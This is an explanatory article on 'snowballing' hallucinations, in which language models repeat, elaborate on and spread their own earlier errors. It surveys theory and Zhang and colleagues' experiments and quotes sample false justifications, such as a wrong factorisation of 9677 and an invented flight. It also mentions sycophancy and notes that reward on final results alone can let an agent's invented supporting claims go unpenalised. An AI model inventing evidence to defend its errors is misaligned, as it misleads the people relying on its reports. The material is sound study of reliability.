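# Snowballing hallucinations: how language models keep to and build on their own earlier errors

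## What it means for a model to build on its own error

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model itself has written. A false statement early in the text can therefore affect what the model writes later. Researchers call this *snowballing* when the earlier error causes further errors that the model would not otherwise make. The problem matters especially for agents, language models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as web search, because an agent may reread its own findings many times before a person looks at them.

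### How output becomes input

A token is a piece of text, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token from the tokens before it. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer for lay readers, gives the example "Mary had a little", which a model will complete with "lamb" much as a person would.

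To write anything longer, the program repeats the prediction. It scores every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the sequence and runs again on the lengthened sequence. Raschka, in *Autoregressive text generation*, works through the prompt "Every effort moves you": if the model selects a comma, the next run receives those four words plus the comma. In symbols, with *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the output tokens, the model selects token *t* using the probabilities

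P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

When a model predicts the next token, it conditions on both the prompt and its own earlier tokens. Chat systems mark whose turn each passage belongs to, but they don't mark which passages are true.

The *context* is all the text a model takes as input when it generates the next token, including its own earlier output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* describes how the context grows during a conversation, as each response becomes part of the input for the next turn, and gives a limit of up to a million tokens for the company's larger models. A model sometimes writes "that was wrong" after a mistake, but generation only adds tokens, so the mistaken sentence stays in the context ahead of the correction unless the surrounding software removes it.

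A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines it as a confident, plausible falsehood. An earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), separates "extrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, from "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the user's prompt. A model can go on to build on either kind. Hallucinations need not concern obscure facts, and the paper's example of an intrinsic one is a model that counted two or three Ds in DEEPSEEK in all ten trials.

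Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave the effect its name. They applied it to a fairly narrow case, in which a model justifies a wrong answer with false claims that it can recognise as false when asked separately. The 2024 conference version by Zhang and colleagues has the broader wording that has since stuck: early mistakes lead to mistakes that the model would not otherwise make. "Otherwise" makes this a claim about cause, and it implies a comparison between two contexts:

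P(new error | context with the earlier error) > P(new error | same context with that error corrected).

An ordinary transcript supplies only the left-hand side, so researchers have to construct the right-hand side. Much of the experimental work on snowballing consists of ways to do this.

### Persistence, elaboration and spread

Suppose a town council asks an agent to write a short history of a footbridge. According to an inspection report in the agent's context, the bridge closed in March 2016, but the agent writes that it closed in 2018. So far, this is an ordinary intrinsic hallucination.

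Later the agent compiles a timeline and again gives 2018, although the inspection report is still in its context. The error now appears in two places, but the agent has added no new falsehood. This is *persistence*, in which the model repeats or keeps an error already in its context.

Another document records that the bridge failed a safety test in February 2016. To explain the two-year gap between that test and a closure in 2018, the agent writes that the council paid for temporary repairs which kept the bridge open. No document mentions any repairs. This is *elaboration*, in which the model makes new false claims that support an earlier error. Zhang and colleagues mainly studied this form. In one example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and then gave a false factorisation.

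The agent then miscopies two more dates, for the bridge's reopening and the contractor's hiring, although both are clearly printed. Neither mistake supports the 2018 date or follows from it. If the earlier errors in the context made these careless ones more likely, the effect is called *spread*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call spread across the turns of a long task "self-conditioning" in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

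The distinction affects how hard the errors are to find and fix. An editor who discovers that 2018 is wrong can search for it and fix every copy. The invented repairs are harder to handle because they make the wrong date look corroborated and remain in the text after the editor corrects the date. Spread is the hardest to see because nothing in the wording connects the contractor's date to the closure date. A link between the two mistakes can't be established from a single transcript, only from error rates over many runs.

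Zhang and colleagues write that a model "over-commits" to early mistakes. Commitment here means that once a claim is in the context, later text agrees with it more often than it would have otherwise. Researchers can measure this behaviour without assuming that the model wants to be consistent. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts how often a model drops a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. Some evidence also fits poorly with the idea that the model is defending its story. A speaker defending a position would presumably stop after giving it up, but in the experiments of *Contextual Drag* (2026), a wrong draft in the context could still lower a model's performance on its next attempt after the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong.

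### What can pass for snowballing

A string of false claims is weak evidence of snowballing, because at least four other things produce one.

A model that knows nothing about a subject will make repeated errors about it, whether or not it has an earlier error to build on. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday in three separate attempts and got three different wrong dates, none of which could have caused the others. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate hallucinations where the model lacks the correct answer from those where it has the required knowledge but errs anyway.

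The usual check for this, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, is to present the later claim to the same model in a fresh session. If the model rejects the claim there, ignorance does not explain the error, but an earlier mistake may not explain it either. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is, and a model can be both informed and certain and still be wrong for reasons unrelated to any earlier mistake. The check can also miss real cases, because Zhang and colleagues do not count a false claim as snowballed if the model fails to reject it. For example, an agent that knows nothing about any bridge repairs may be unable to reject a claim about them, yet it might never have mentioned repairs if it had read the closure date correctly.

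In long answers, unsupported claims can cluster because the model doesn't know the topic. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim. The ratio reached 2.85 at the upper end of the model sizes tested. It fell to 1.71 when the comparison included only answers with at least one claim of each kind, where the model evidently knew something about the topic. A good part of the clustering therefore came from topics the model did not know. The rest may come from the model building on its own errors, but knowledge can also be patchy within a topic. A model may know about a politician's career but nothing about her childhood, and claims about her childhood tend to appear together. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the first error themselves.

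**Sound inference from a wrong premise.** Suppose the agent writes that the bridge closed in 2018, when it closed in 2016. The bridge reopened in 2021, so the agent subtracts correctly but concludes that it was shut for three years instead of five. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "accumulation error", a step that is valid in itself but rests on at least one false premise. A "native error" is a fresh mistake, such as a miscalculation.

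The two can be told apart by checking whether the step follows from its own premises. Correcting the earlier error would not separate them, because the false "three years" would disappear along with the false 2018, just as the invented repairs might. Mukherjee and colleagues have a model identify, for each step in a mathematical solution, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks the step's arithmetic on its own and its logic against only those premises. A step that passes both checks but depends on a faulty one counts as an accumulation error. Checking steps this way raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues apply the same principle when scoring a running sum. If a model wrongly has 40 as its total, adds 7 and writes 47, it gets credit for that turn. Otherwise, one early slip would make the model appear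 to have lost the ability to add.

If the council's own request had said that the bridge closed in 2018, the agent might have adopted that date. This is called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the facts. An experimenter can separate it from snowballing by moving the same wrong answer from the user's turn to the model's own earlier turn. If the model were only deferring to the user, it should then stop accepting the wrong answer.

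A model's own text evidently influences its answers roughly as much as a user's text does. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models by attributing a wrong answer or an opinion either to the user or to the model itself. In spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by 39% on average when the wrong answer came from the user and by 37% when it appeared as the model's own. In coding, the falls were 45% and 36%. On controversial opinions, the model's own text had the larger effect, as 28% of responses changed sides to match a view attributed to the model and 18% to match the user's. The two conditions were not always matched, since in coding the model's supposed mistake appeared in five earlier turns and the user's suggestion only once.

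Nikeghbal and colleagues showed seven models the same argument against a correct answer, once without attribution and once with a note that the model had produced it in an earlier session. The models gave up the correct answer 48.7% of the time without attribution and 55.7% of the time with the note. The increase ranged from half a percentage point, in a model that gave up the correct answer almost every time in both conditions, to 18.7 points. Because the attribution came from the prompt, some of the increase may also reflect deference to the user.

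**Decline in long contexts.** Errors that become more frequent late in a task may come from the length of the context rather than its content. Anthropic's documentation uses the term "context rot" for the loss of accuracy and recall as the context grows. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small open models became less accurate even when the added text was blank space, although Gemini's score on one set of school mathematics problems rose at 30,000 tokens. The effect also depends on the model and the test. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), removing irrelevant text until a quarter of the context remained raised the score of Anthropic's small Haiku model from 0.196 to 0.279 on a long-context benchmark, while the larger Opus and GPT-5.5 were already at the ceiling.

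The effect of errors can be separated from the effect of length by keeping the length fixed and varying only the errors. In the footbridge example, one would run the agent to the same point many times, correct 2018 to 2016 in half of the runs, and compare how it handles the remaining dates. Any decline that still appears with a clean history is due to length. Sinha and colleagues used this comparison to isolate self-conditioning.

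### Where an error can sit

So far, the wrong date has been in the agent's earlier turns, which is the simplest place for it. The text there normally stays unchanged as long as the conversation fits into the context.

An error can also begin in a reasoning trace, the long chain of thought that a *reasoning model* writes before it answers. Developers train these models to do this, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward). An error in the trace can shape the answer without appearing in it. Products differ in whether they keep the trace in the context for later turns. By default, Anthropic's system keeps it for newer Opus and Sonnet models and removes it for older ones and for all Haiku models. If the system removes the trace, a misread date carries over to the next turn only if it appeared in the visible answer.

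Errors are more troublesome when a summary carries them, because the agent may lose the evidence it needs to correct them. When a conversation approaches the context limit, Anthropic's "compaction" feature replaces its earlier parts with an automatic summary, and another option clears old tool results. Either operation can remove the inspection report but leave the words "closed in 2018". Until then, the agent could have reread the report. Afterward, 2018 is the only date it has, so it is reasonable for the agent to repeat it. The agent was at first persisting in an error, but now it is reasoning soundly from a wrong premise, and nothing in its context shows the change.

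Finally, a *memory store* holds notes, summaries or records that an agent saves outside its context and retrieves later, perhaps in a new session. If the agent saved "Bridge closed March 2018" without a page reference, the note comes back as input that looks much like any other retrieved fact.

The software that moves text between these places is the agent's harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. According to the same guide, an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound over many turns. The guide defines the *trajectory* as the full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and outputs on one task. A trajectory can hold far more than the model's context does at any moment. If the operators keep it, a person can still find the inspection report and the step where the agent misread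 it, long after both have dropped out of the context.

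## Why theory predicts that errors will breed errors

There are several reasons to expect snowballing, some of which predate chatbots. Training on correct text may leave a model unprepared for its own mistakes. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict the faults in that writing. And some questions take more computation than a model can do before it writes the first word of its answer. Separate calculations estimate how quickly errors add up in a long task. People quote these calculations more often than the explanations, but the best-known formula does not account for snowballing.

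### Training on other people's text

During its initial training, a model always predicts from the real text of a document. If it predicts "dog" where the document has "cat", the training procedure counts the error and then supplies "cat" as input for the next prediction. The model never has to continue from its own wrong guess. When people use the model, no document supplies the right token, so a wrong guess becomes part of the input.

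In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named this mismatch *exposure bias*, because training exposes the model only to real text and never to its own predictions. They worked with an older type of network on summarisation, translation and image captioning. They worried that an odd word would put the network in a situation unlike anything in its training, making it more likely to pick another odd word, and so on.

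Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, made the idea precise with a result from imitation learning, the field in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert. A car that has learned to drive only from good drivers has no example of how to get back from the verge. Suppose that a model errs with average probability ε per step as long as everything before that step is right, and that it writes *T* tokens. Its expected total error *R* then lies between two bounds:

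*T*ε ≤ *R* ≤ *T*²ε.

At the lower bound, earlier errors don't affect later ones. The upper bound covers the worst case, in which the model never recovers from its first error. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 500, the bounds are half an error and 250 errors. That range is too wide to predict much, so finding where a real model falls within it requires measurement.

Arora and colleagues measured this accumulation of error in a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. They gave it 20,000 openings of Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long, and had it continue them to up to 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, with extra training on those articles, stood in for the expert. The accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. When the program always took the most probable token, the total error was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation, compared with 25% higher when it drew tokens at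 random from a somewhat flattened distribution. Perplexity, the standard test score for language models, did not reveal the problem, because it correlated almost perfectly with the average error per step (0.9997) but only loosely with the length-adjusted accumulated error (0.40).

"Error" in this study means a departure from the expert's probabilities rather than a false statement. The typical symptom was text that repeated one sentence over and over, which current models seldom do. The evidence was also disputed at the time. Arora and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by He and others that found language models could recover on their own from a flawed context.

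A more basic difficulty in applying exposure bias to hallucinations is that a false statement need not make the context look strange. "The bridge closed in 2018" is as ordinary a sentence as "The bridge closed in 2016", and training data contains many like it. Exposure bias may explain why a model does worse after garbled text, but it gives little reason to expect more errors after a fluent and plausible falsehood.

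### Good prediction of flawed writing

The text-prediction account covers plausible falsehoods, and under this account, snowballing is a consequence of successful training. Errors cluster in human writing. A page with three wrong dates is more likely than other pages to contain a fourth, because the same careless person wrote all of it. A model that predicts text well should learn this pattern and become more likely to produce an error when the preceding text contains errors.

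A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that nine documents in ten come from careful writers, who get 1% of their dates wrong, and the tenth comes from a careless writer, who gets 20% wrong. Before seeing any dates, a predictor should give the first one a 2.9% chance of being wrong (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20). After one wrong date, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 10% to 69%, and the probability that the next date is wrong rises to 14%. After two wrong dates, it is almost 20%. The dates may have nothing to do with each other, so errors can spread this way to unrelated facts.

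A similar explanation applies when models elaborate on an error. People who write "No, 9677 is not prime" usually go on to give a factor, and they rarely take the answer back. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models produce snowballed hallucinations because training teaches them to write continuations consistent with the context. GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 is consistent with its earlier claim that the number is not prime.

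Sinha and colleagues connect self-conditioning to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context, such as worked examples in a developer's prompt, without further training. The model's own earlier answers also serve as examples, and if many of them are wrong, the most likely continuation is another wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a drift toward a personality that makes errors. They also suggest that greater size might not have eliminated self-conditioning in their tests because larger models are known to be better at finding the likely continuation of a context. *Reliability Scales Inversely* later compared model sizes on long answers.

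So the two accounts imply different effects of scale on snowballing. If exposure bias were the only cause, a better model would snowball less, because a lower ε lowers both bounds. But a better predictor might snowball more if the only cause were text prediction.

However, text prediction alone does not make errors more frequent as a task goes on. If a model drew its dates from the probabilities in the example above, each correct date would count as evidence of a careful writer, just as each wrong one would count as evidence of a careless writer. Errors would cluster in some documents, but the average rate would stay at 2.9% from the first date to the last. The average rises only if the model also makes mistakes that the writers it imitates would not have made, such as slips in copying or arithmetic. Those slips then count as evidence of a careless writer and make further errors more likely.

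It is also uncertain how far this account applies to a finished chatbot. After training a chat model to predict text, developers train it further, partly to make it behave like one consistently careful writer. If that training worked perfectly, the model would not treat a wrong date as evidence that the author is careless.

### Questions that need more than one step

Neither account explains why the first error occurs. Zhang and colleagues explain it for one class of questions using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

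A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, produces each token by passing its context through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A larger problem means more work for each layer, but not more layers. This matters little for a problem that splits into independent parts, but more for finding a route through a list of one-way flights, because each leg starts from the city where the previous one ended.

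The complexity class TC⁰ roughly describes what such a fixed stack can compute. It contains the problems that a circuit can solve when its depth stays constant as the input grows, its number of gates grows at most polynomially, and each gate can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are on. Adding a list of numbers is one such problem. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer with limited numerical precision can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ in a single generation step.

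That limit becomes a problem when a model answers before it explains. GPT-4 and ChatGPT began more than 95% of their answers to Zhang and colleagues' questions with "Yes" or "No". If the question is outside TC⁰, the model has to produce that word before it can work out the answer, so on hard enough inputs the word must sometimes be wrong. The wrong word then stays in the context, and an explanation that fits it will contain something false.

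To apply the theorem to flights and prime numbers, Zhang and colleagues had to make two unproven assumptions about L, the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory (an amount proportional to the logarithm of the input's size). Everything in TC⁰ is also in L. The first assumption is the usual conjecture that L also contains problems too sequential for TC⁰. Zhang and colleagues describe graph connectivity, the general form of the flight question, as one of the hardest problems in L, so if TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ would contain all of L. The problem is at least as hard with one-way flights, so the argument still holds. The second assumption is that primality testing lies outside L, and therefore outside TC⁰.

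Even if both conjectures hold, the theorem does not directly apply to the experiments. Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't rule out a circuit that handles every input up to some fixed size. A big enough circuit could store the answers. The test questions involved twelve flights or a number below 20,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the limit applies only above a certain level of difficulty, but the theory does not determine where that level lies for GPT-4.

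Models also seem to reach practical limits well before the theoretical one. Sinha and colleagues note that their running-sum task is in TC⁰, so in principle a transformer could learn to add the whole list in one step. Yet DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers when they had to answer without written reasoning. The TC⁰ argument therefore gives a general reason why immediate answers to sequential questions are risky, but it probably doesn't explain why GPT-4 got 9677 wrong.

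Written reasoning relaxes the limit because each new token gives the model another pass through its layers. But the intermediate steps also become part of the context, and any of them can be wrong.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and that each step is independent of the others. The probability that it gets *t* steps right in a row is *p*ᵗ. To find the longest task that it completes with probability *s*, set *p*ᴴ equal to *s* and solve for *H*:

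*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

This is the horizon formula in Sinha and colleagues' paper. For an even chance of success (*s* = 0.5), a model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a horizon of about 693. When the error rate is small, the horizon is close to 0.693/(1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long.

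The same calculation is behind a well-known argument that language models have no future. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed a slide at New York University titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means generating text token by token). If each token has probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially toward zero as *n* grows. At an error rate of 1% per token, only 37% of 100-token answers would be correct.

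Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists its assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from one. In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. LeCun still repeated the "doomed" verdict at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

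The assumption of no recovery is the hardest to defend. The formula counts an answer as a failure even if the model writes a wrong date and corrects it in the next sentence, though a reader may end up with the right date. Treating all tokens alike is also doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that correctness depends on a small share of key tokens, roughly 5% to 10%, and that the rest are nearly always right. If only 20 tokens in a long answer could go wrong, each with a probability of 1%, the answer would be entirely correct 82% of the time. Their argument is based on other people's findings, though, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities on a single benchmark.

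*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is a direct counterexample to this pessimistic conclusion. By the horizon formula, an even chance of completing a million steps perfectly requires an error rate below 0.7 per million. No single model call was that reliable, so the system split a disk-moving puzzle among agents that each handled a tiny part, and it settled the answers by voting. The error rate per step stayed stable as the puzzle grew. This shows that exponential decay is a property of a particular set-up, which engineers can change, though it does not show that one model writing freely would manage the same.

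The formula *p*ᵗ assumes that *p* is the same at every step, so it gives long tasks a high failure rate even when no error affects the next step. A decline in success with task length is therefore not evidence that errors cause more errors.

A falling *p* would not prove that earlier errors cause later ones either. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes failures on long, repetitive tasks to small inaccuracies in the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens. These inaccuracies accumulate until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. A formula with two adjustable numbers fitted the accuracy of two Gemini models and DeepSeek R1 well on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. On this account, accuracy can fall with length before the context contains a false statement.

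### When one error raises the risk of the next

The simplest way to put snowballing into the arithmetic is to use two error rates. Let the model err with probability *a* after a correct step and with a higher probability *b* after an error. If *e*ₜ is the probability of an error at step *t*, then

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *a*(1 − *e*ₜ) + *b* *e*ₜ.

In the long run the probability stops changing. Setting both sides equal to *e* and solving gives

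*e* = *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*).

If *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.30, an error makes the next step six times as likely to be wrong. The long-run error rate is then 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%, so over 100 steps the model makes an average of between six and seven errors instead of five. The increase is small because, after an error, the model gets the next step right 70% of the time and returns to its lower error rate. On average, each error leads to only a third of an additional one.

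The long-run rate becomes alarming only when *b* is very high:

| Error rate after an error (*b*), with *a* = 0.05 | Long-run error rate | Average length of a run of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no dependence) | 5% | 1.05 steps |
| 0.30 | 6.7% | 1.4 steps |
| 0.55 | 10% | 2.2 steps |
| 0.80 | 20% | 5 steps |
| 0.95 | 50% | 20 steps |

If a task tolerates no errors, the probability of success is (1 − *a*)ᵗ, which doesn't depend on *b* because *b* applies only after the first error. With *a* = 0.05, the model completes 20 steps without an error 36% of the time. Snowballing matters in work that continues after a mistake and is still useful if most of it is right, such as a long research report.

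The two rates are also unlikely to be fixed properties of a model. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses a closely related pair of rates for systems in which one model call revises the output of another. The corruption rate, the share of right answers that a revision spoils, corresponds to *a*, and the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that it repairs, corresponds to 1 − *b*. In one test, a model revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them (8%) when it had only the program and the task. Adding material from another model to the prompt raised this to 100 (28%).

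A model's context normally contains much more than the previous step, so a single good step may not wipe the slate clean. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, sketch the opposite extreme, in which every earlier error continues to add to the risk. Let *q* be the error rate with a clean history, and let each past error add *c*. The error rate at step *t* is then *q* plus *c* times the expected number of errors so far. Each step therefore raises the rate by a factor of 1 + *c*, which gives

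*q*ₜ = *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹.

If the error rate again starts at 5% and each earlier error adds five percentage points, a fifth of the 25 points in the two-rate example, the rate reaches 13% at step 20 and 34% at step 40. By step 63 the formula no longer works, because it gives a probability above one. Liu and colleagues present it as a qualitative approximation and do not fit it to data. They note that real errors interact in less regular ways and that the influence of old text may fade. Still, comparing the two models shows that a weak effect that lasts can cause far more errors than a strong one that ends with the next correct step.

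Between these extremes, suppose that an error affects only the following *w* steps. The long-run rate becomes *q*/(1 − *cw*), as long as *cw* is below one. With the same numbers and a reach of ten steps, the rate settles at 10%. As the reach approaches 20 steps, each error causes close to one more on average, and the rate no longer settles at a low level. How long errors stay in the model's input therefore matters as much as how strongly each one affects later steps. An agent that retrieves old notes from a memory store can extend an error's reach well beyond the context.

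### Whether training can teach recovery

All of these arguments are weaker for models that have learned from their own mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues proposed training models this way in 2015. They first trained a model on real text in the ordinary way, then gradually had it write more of each sequence itself and rewarded it according to how closely the finished text matched a reference. The premise of exposure bias no longer held, because the model practised on contexts that included its own errors.

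Developers now use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to produce reasoning models, often rewarding only the final result. A model that corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer earns the reward, while one that sticks to the mistake usually does not. In the two-rate model, such training would lower *b*. It could also weaken the tendency to follow errors with more errors, since the most likely continuation of a flawed solution is no longer the one rewarded. Sinha and colleagues suggest this training as one reason why the reasoning models they tested did not self-condition. Another possible reason they give is that the software removed the models' earlier reasoning from the context, so each turn began largely afresh.

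An agent that can recover from errors may be much more likely to survive a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model of an agent that can be working correctly, in error or irreversibly failed. At each step, a working agent has a 3% chance of falling into error, and an agent in error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never recovers from errors, it has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering from an error at each step, the chance is about 60%. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and say that in this model long-run survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors.

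Detecting errors is the difficult part. Liu and colleagues analyse a system that checks each intermediate result, tries again if the check fails and keeps the first result that passes. Allowing more attempts makes the system less likely to run out of them, but it doesn't make the accepted results more reliable. In the worst case, where the system can never repair a wrong result it has accepted, fewer than about 1 in 2,000 accepted results can be wrong if the system is to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 steps.

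Rewarding final success can also leave errors unpenalised. In mathematics or programming, a wrong step often ruins an answer that a computer can check, so training can penalise the step. The town council's footbridge history has no such test. If the people or programs scoring the history do not look up the closure date, an agent that writes 2018 and invents repairs to explain it may receive as high a reward as one that goes back to the inspection report.

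## The experiments that named the effect

Elaboration is easiest to study when a model can defend a wrong answer only by inventing something that a researcher can check. Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions based on this principle. In April and May 2023, they tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on these questions. The 2024 conference version of their paper adds the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

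### Three sets of questions, one right answer in each

In the first set, the model has to say whether a number is prime. All 500 numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the right answer is always yes. A model that answers no usually supports this answer with a factorisation, which must be false.

The second asks whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college. Zhang and colleagues paired the states with twelve colleges and removed by hand every pair for which such a senator existed, so the right answer is always no. A model that answers yes has to name a senator to support its answer. When asked about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 named John P. Hale, who represented New Hampshire but went to Bowdoin College.

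The third lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities, named by letters, and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another. The answer is again always no. In the sample question printed in the paper, the map consists of two separate trees of seven cities. Each tree has a starting city with flights to two others, each of which has flights to two dead ends. The question asks for a route from the start of one tree to a dead end in the other. All 500 questions use this map with different letters, so they are in effect a single puzzle and a poor test of how models handle flight maps in general.

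In one case, GPT-4 gave a route of five flights from city F to city I. Four of them were real, but it invented the third, from K to G, which connects a dead end in one tree to the start of the other.

Zhang and colleagues gave every question in a set the same correct answer because the opposite mistake would leave little to check. For example, a model that wrongly calls a number prime can justify its answer just by saying it found no factors.

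### Putting the claim back to the model

In the first stage, the models received each question with no worked examples, and decoding always selected the most probable next token. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and GPT-3.5 98.40% of the time. Whenever the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it.

In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues checked the false claim in each justification by asking the model about it in a fresh session. For primes, they asked about each supposed factor separately and told the model to reply only yes or no. For senators, they asked one question about the state and another about the college. For flights, they supplied the list again and asked whether the invented flight was on it.

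For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 answered that 13 was not a factor of 9677, so Zhang and colleagues counted the factorisation as a snowballed hallucination.

GPT-3.5 answered 39.9% of the questions correctly, Llama 2 33.3%, and GPT-4, supposedly the strongest of the three, only 16.6%. When each model was later given its own false claims in isolation, GPT-3.5 identified the supporting claim as false for 67% of its wrong answers, GPT-4 for 87% and Llama 2 for 94%. These percentages are averages of three quite different results, as the breakdown shows.

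| Model and date | Flights: wrong | Rejected | Primes: wrong | Rejected | Senators: wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, spring 2023 | 82.0% | 96.6% | 67.8% | 36.9% | 30.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 74.8% | 92.5% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.4% | 97.3% | 49.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 97.0% | 95.7% | 94.6% | 99.4% | 74.2% | 77.1% |
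| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76.2% | 93.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 52.6% | 90.1% |

In 2023, GPT-3.5 rejected nearly all of the flights it had invented but accepted most of its false factors, so many of its mistakes about primes could come from ignorance. Two of the senator figures are also unreliable, though neither error changes the overall findings. GPT-3.5's 2023 figure is given as 68.6%, but the accompanying count, 98 out of 153, is 64%. For March 2024, one table lists 371 wrong answers about senators from GPT-3.5 and another lists 471.

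### Reasoning before answering

If the errors start when a model answers yes or no before reasoning, it should do better when it reasons first. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding "Let's think step by step" to each question. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 3.9% and GPT-3.5's from 60.1% to 9.4%, and neither model made any mistakes on the questions about senators. Llama 2's average did not improve.

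Yet most of the remaining errors were snowballed. GPT-4 gave 58 wrong answers across the three sets, and in 55 of them it relied on a claim that it rejected when asked separately. GPT-3.5 did the same in 123 of its 141 wrong answers, all of them about flights.

These results are compatible, because the prompt delays the model's commitment to an answer but doesn't change what happens after a mistake. In one answer, GPT-3.5 wrote that city E had three onward flights, to N, B and C, when it had only two. In the next step it chose the flight to C, a nonexistent flight that it rejected in a separate session. The early error was now a line of reasoning instead of a "Yes", but the model built on it in the same way. In the two-rate model, the prompt seems to have lowered *a*, the chance of a first error, much more than *b*, the chance of another error after it. GPT-4's total still fell from 1,086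 snowballed claims when it answered directly to 55 when it reasoned first.

The step-by-step prompt helped less when one question contained three problems, such as three pairs of cities to connect. Even with the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 60.2% of these composite questions wrong and GPT-4 got 56.9% wrong. Zhang and colleagues read the outputs and found the models again committing to answers before working them out. The composite prime questions are supposed to contain only primes, but the sample question in the paper asks about 2171, which is 13 × 167.

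Changing how GPT-4 picks tokens made little difference. A higher temperature makes it choose less probable tokens more often, which might sometimes avoid a bad opening. At temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 0.9, its error rates were 83.4%, 82.5% and 81.7% respectively, and it rejected about the same share of its false claims each time.

Beam search is a more direct attempt to undo an early commitment. The program extends several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability, so a candidate with the right opening can end up ranked above one with a wrong opening. Zhang and colleagues could try this only on Llama 2, because OpenAI did not give outsiders the necessary access to its models. With ten candidates, errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, but errors on senators rose from 53% to 73%, and the average stayed at 66.7%. Evidently, a model can assign a higher overall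 probability to a false but coherent answer than to a true one.

### Would a model that always says no pass the test?

On the prime questions, a program that answered "No" to everything would appear to snowball every time without doing any arithmetic. It would get every question wrong in the first stage, then correctly reject every false factor in the second, because no factor proposed for a prime can be right.

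Even without calculation, "no" is the better guess, because only one whole number in thirteen is divisible by 13. The instruction to reply with one word also prevents the model from writing out the division.

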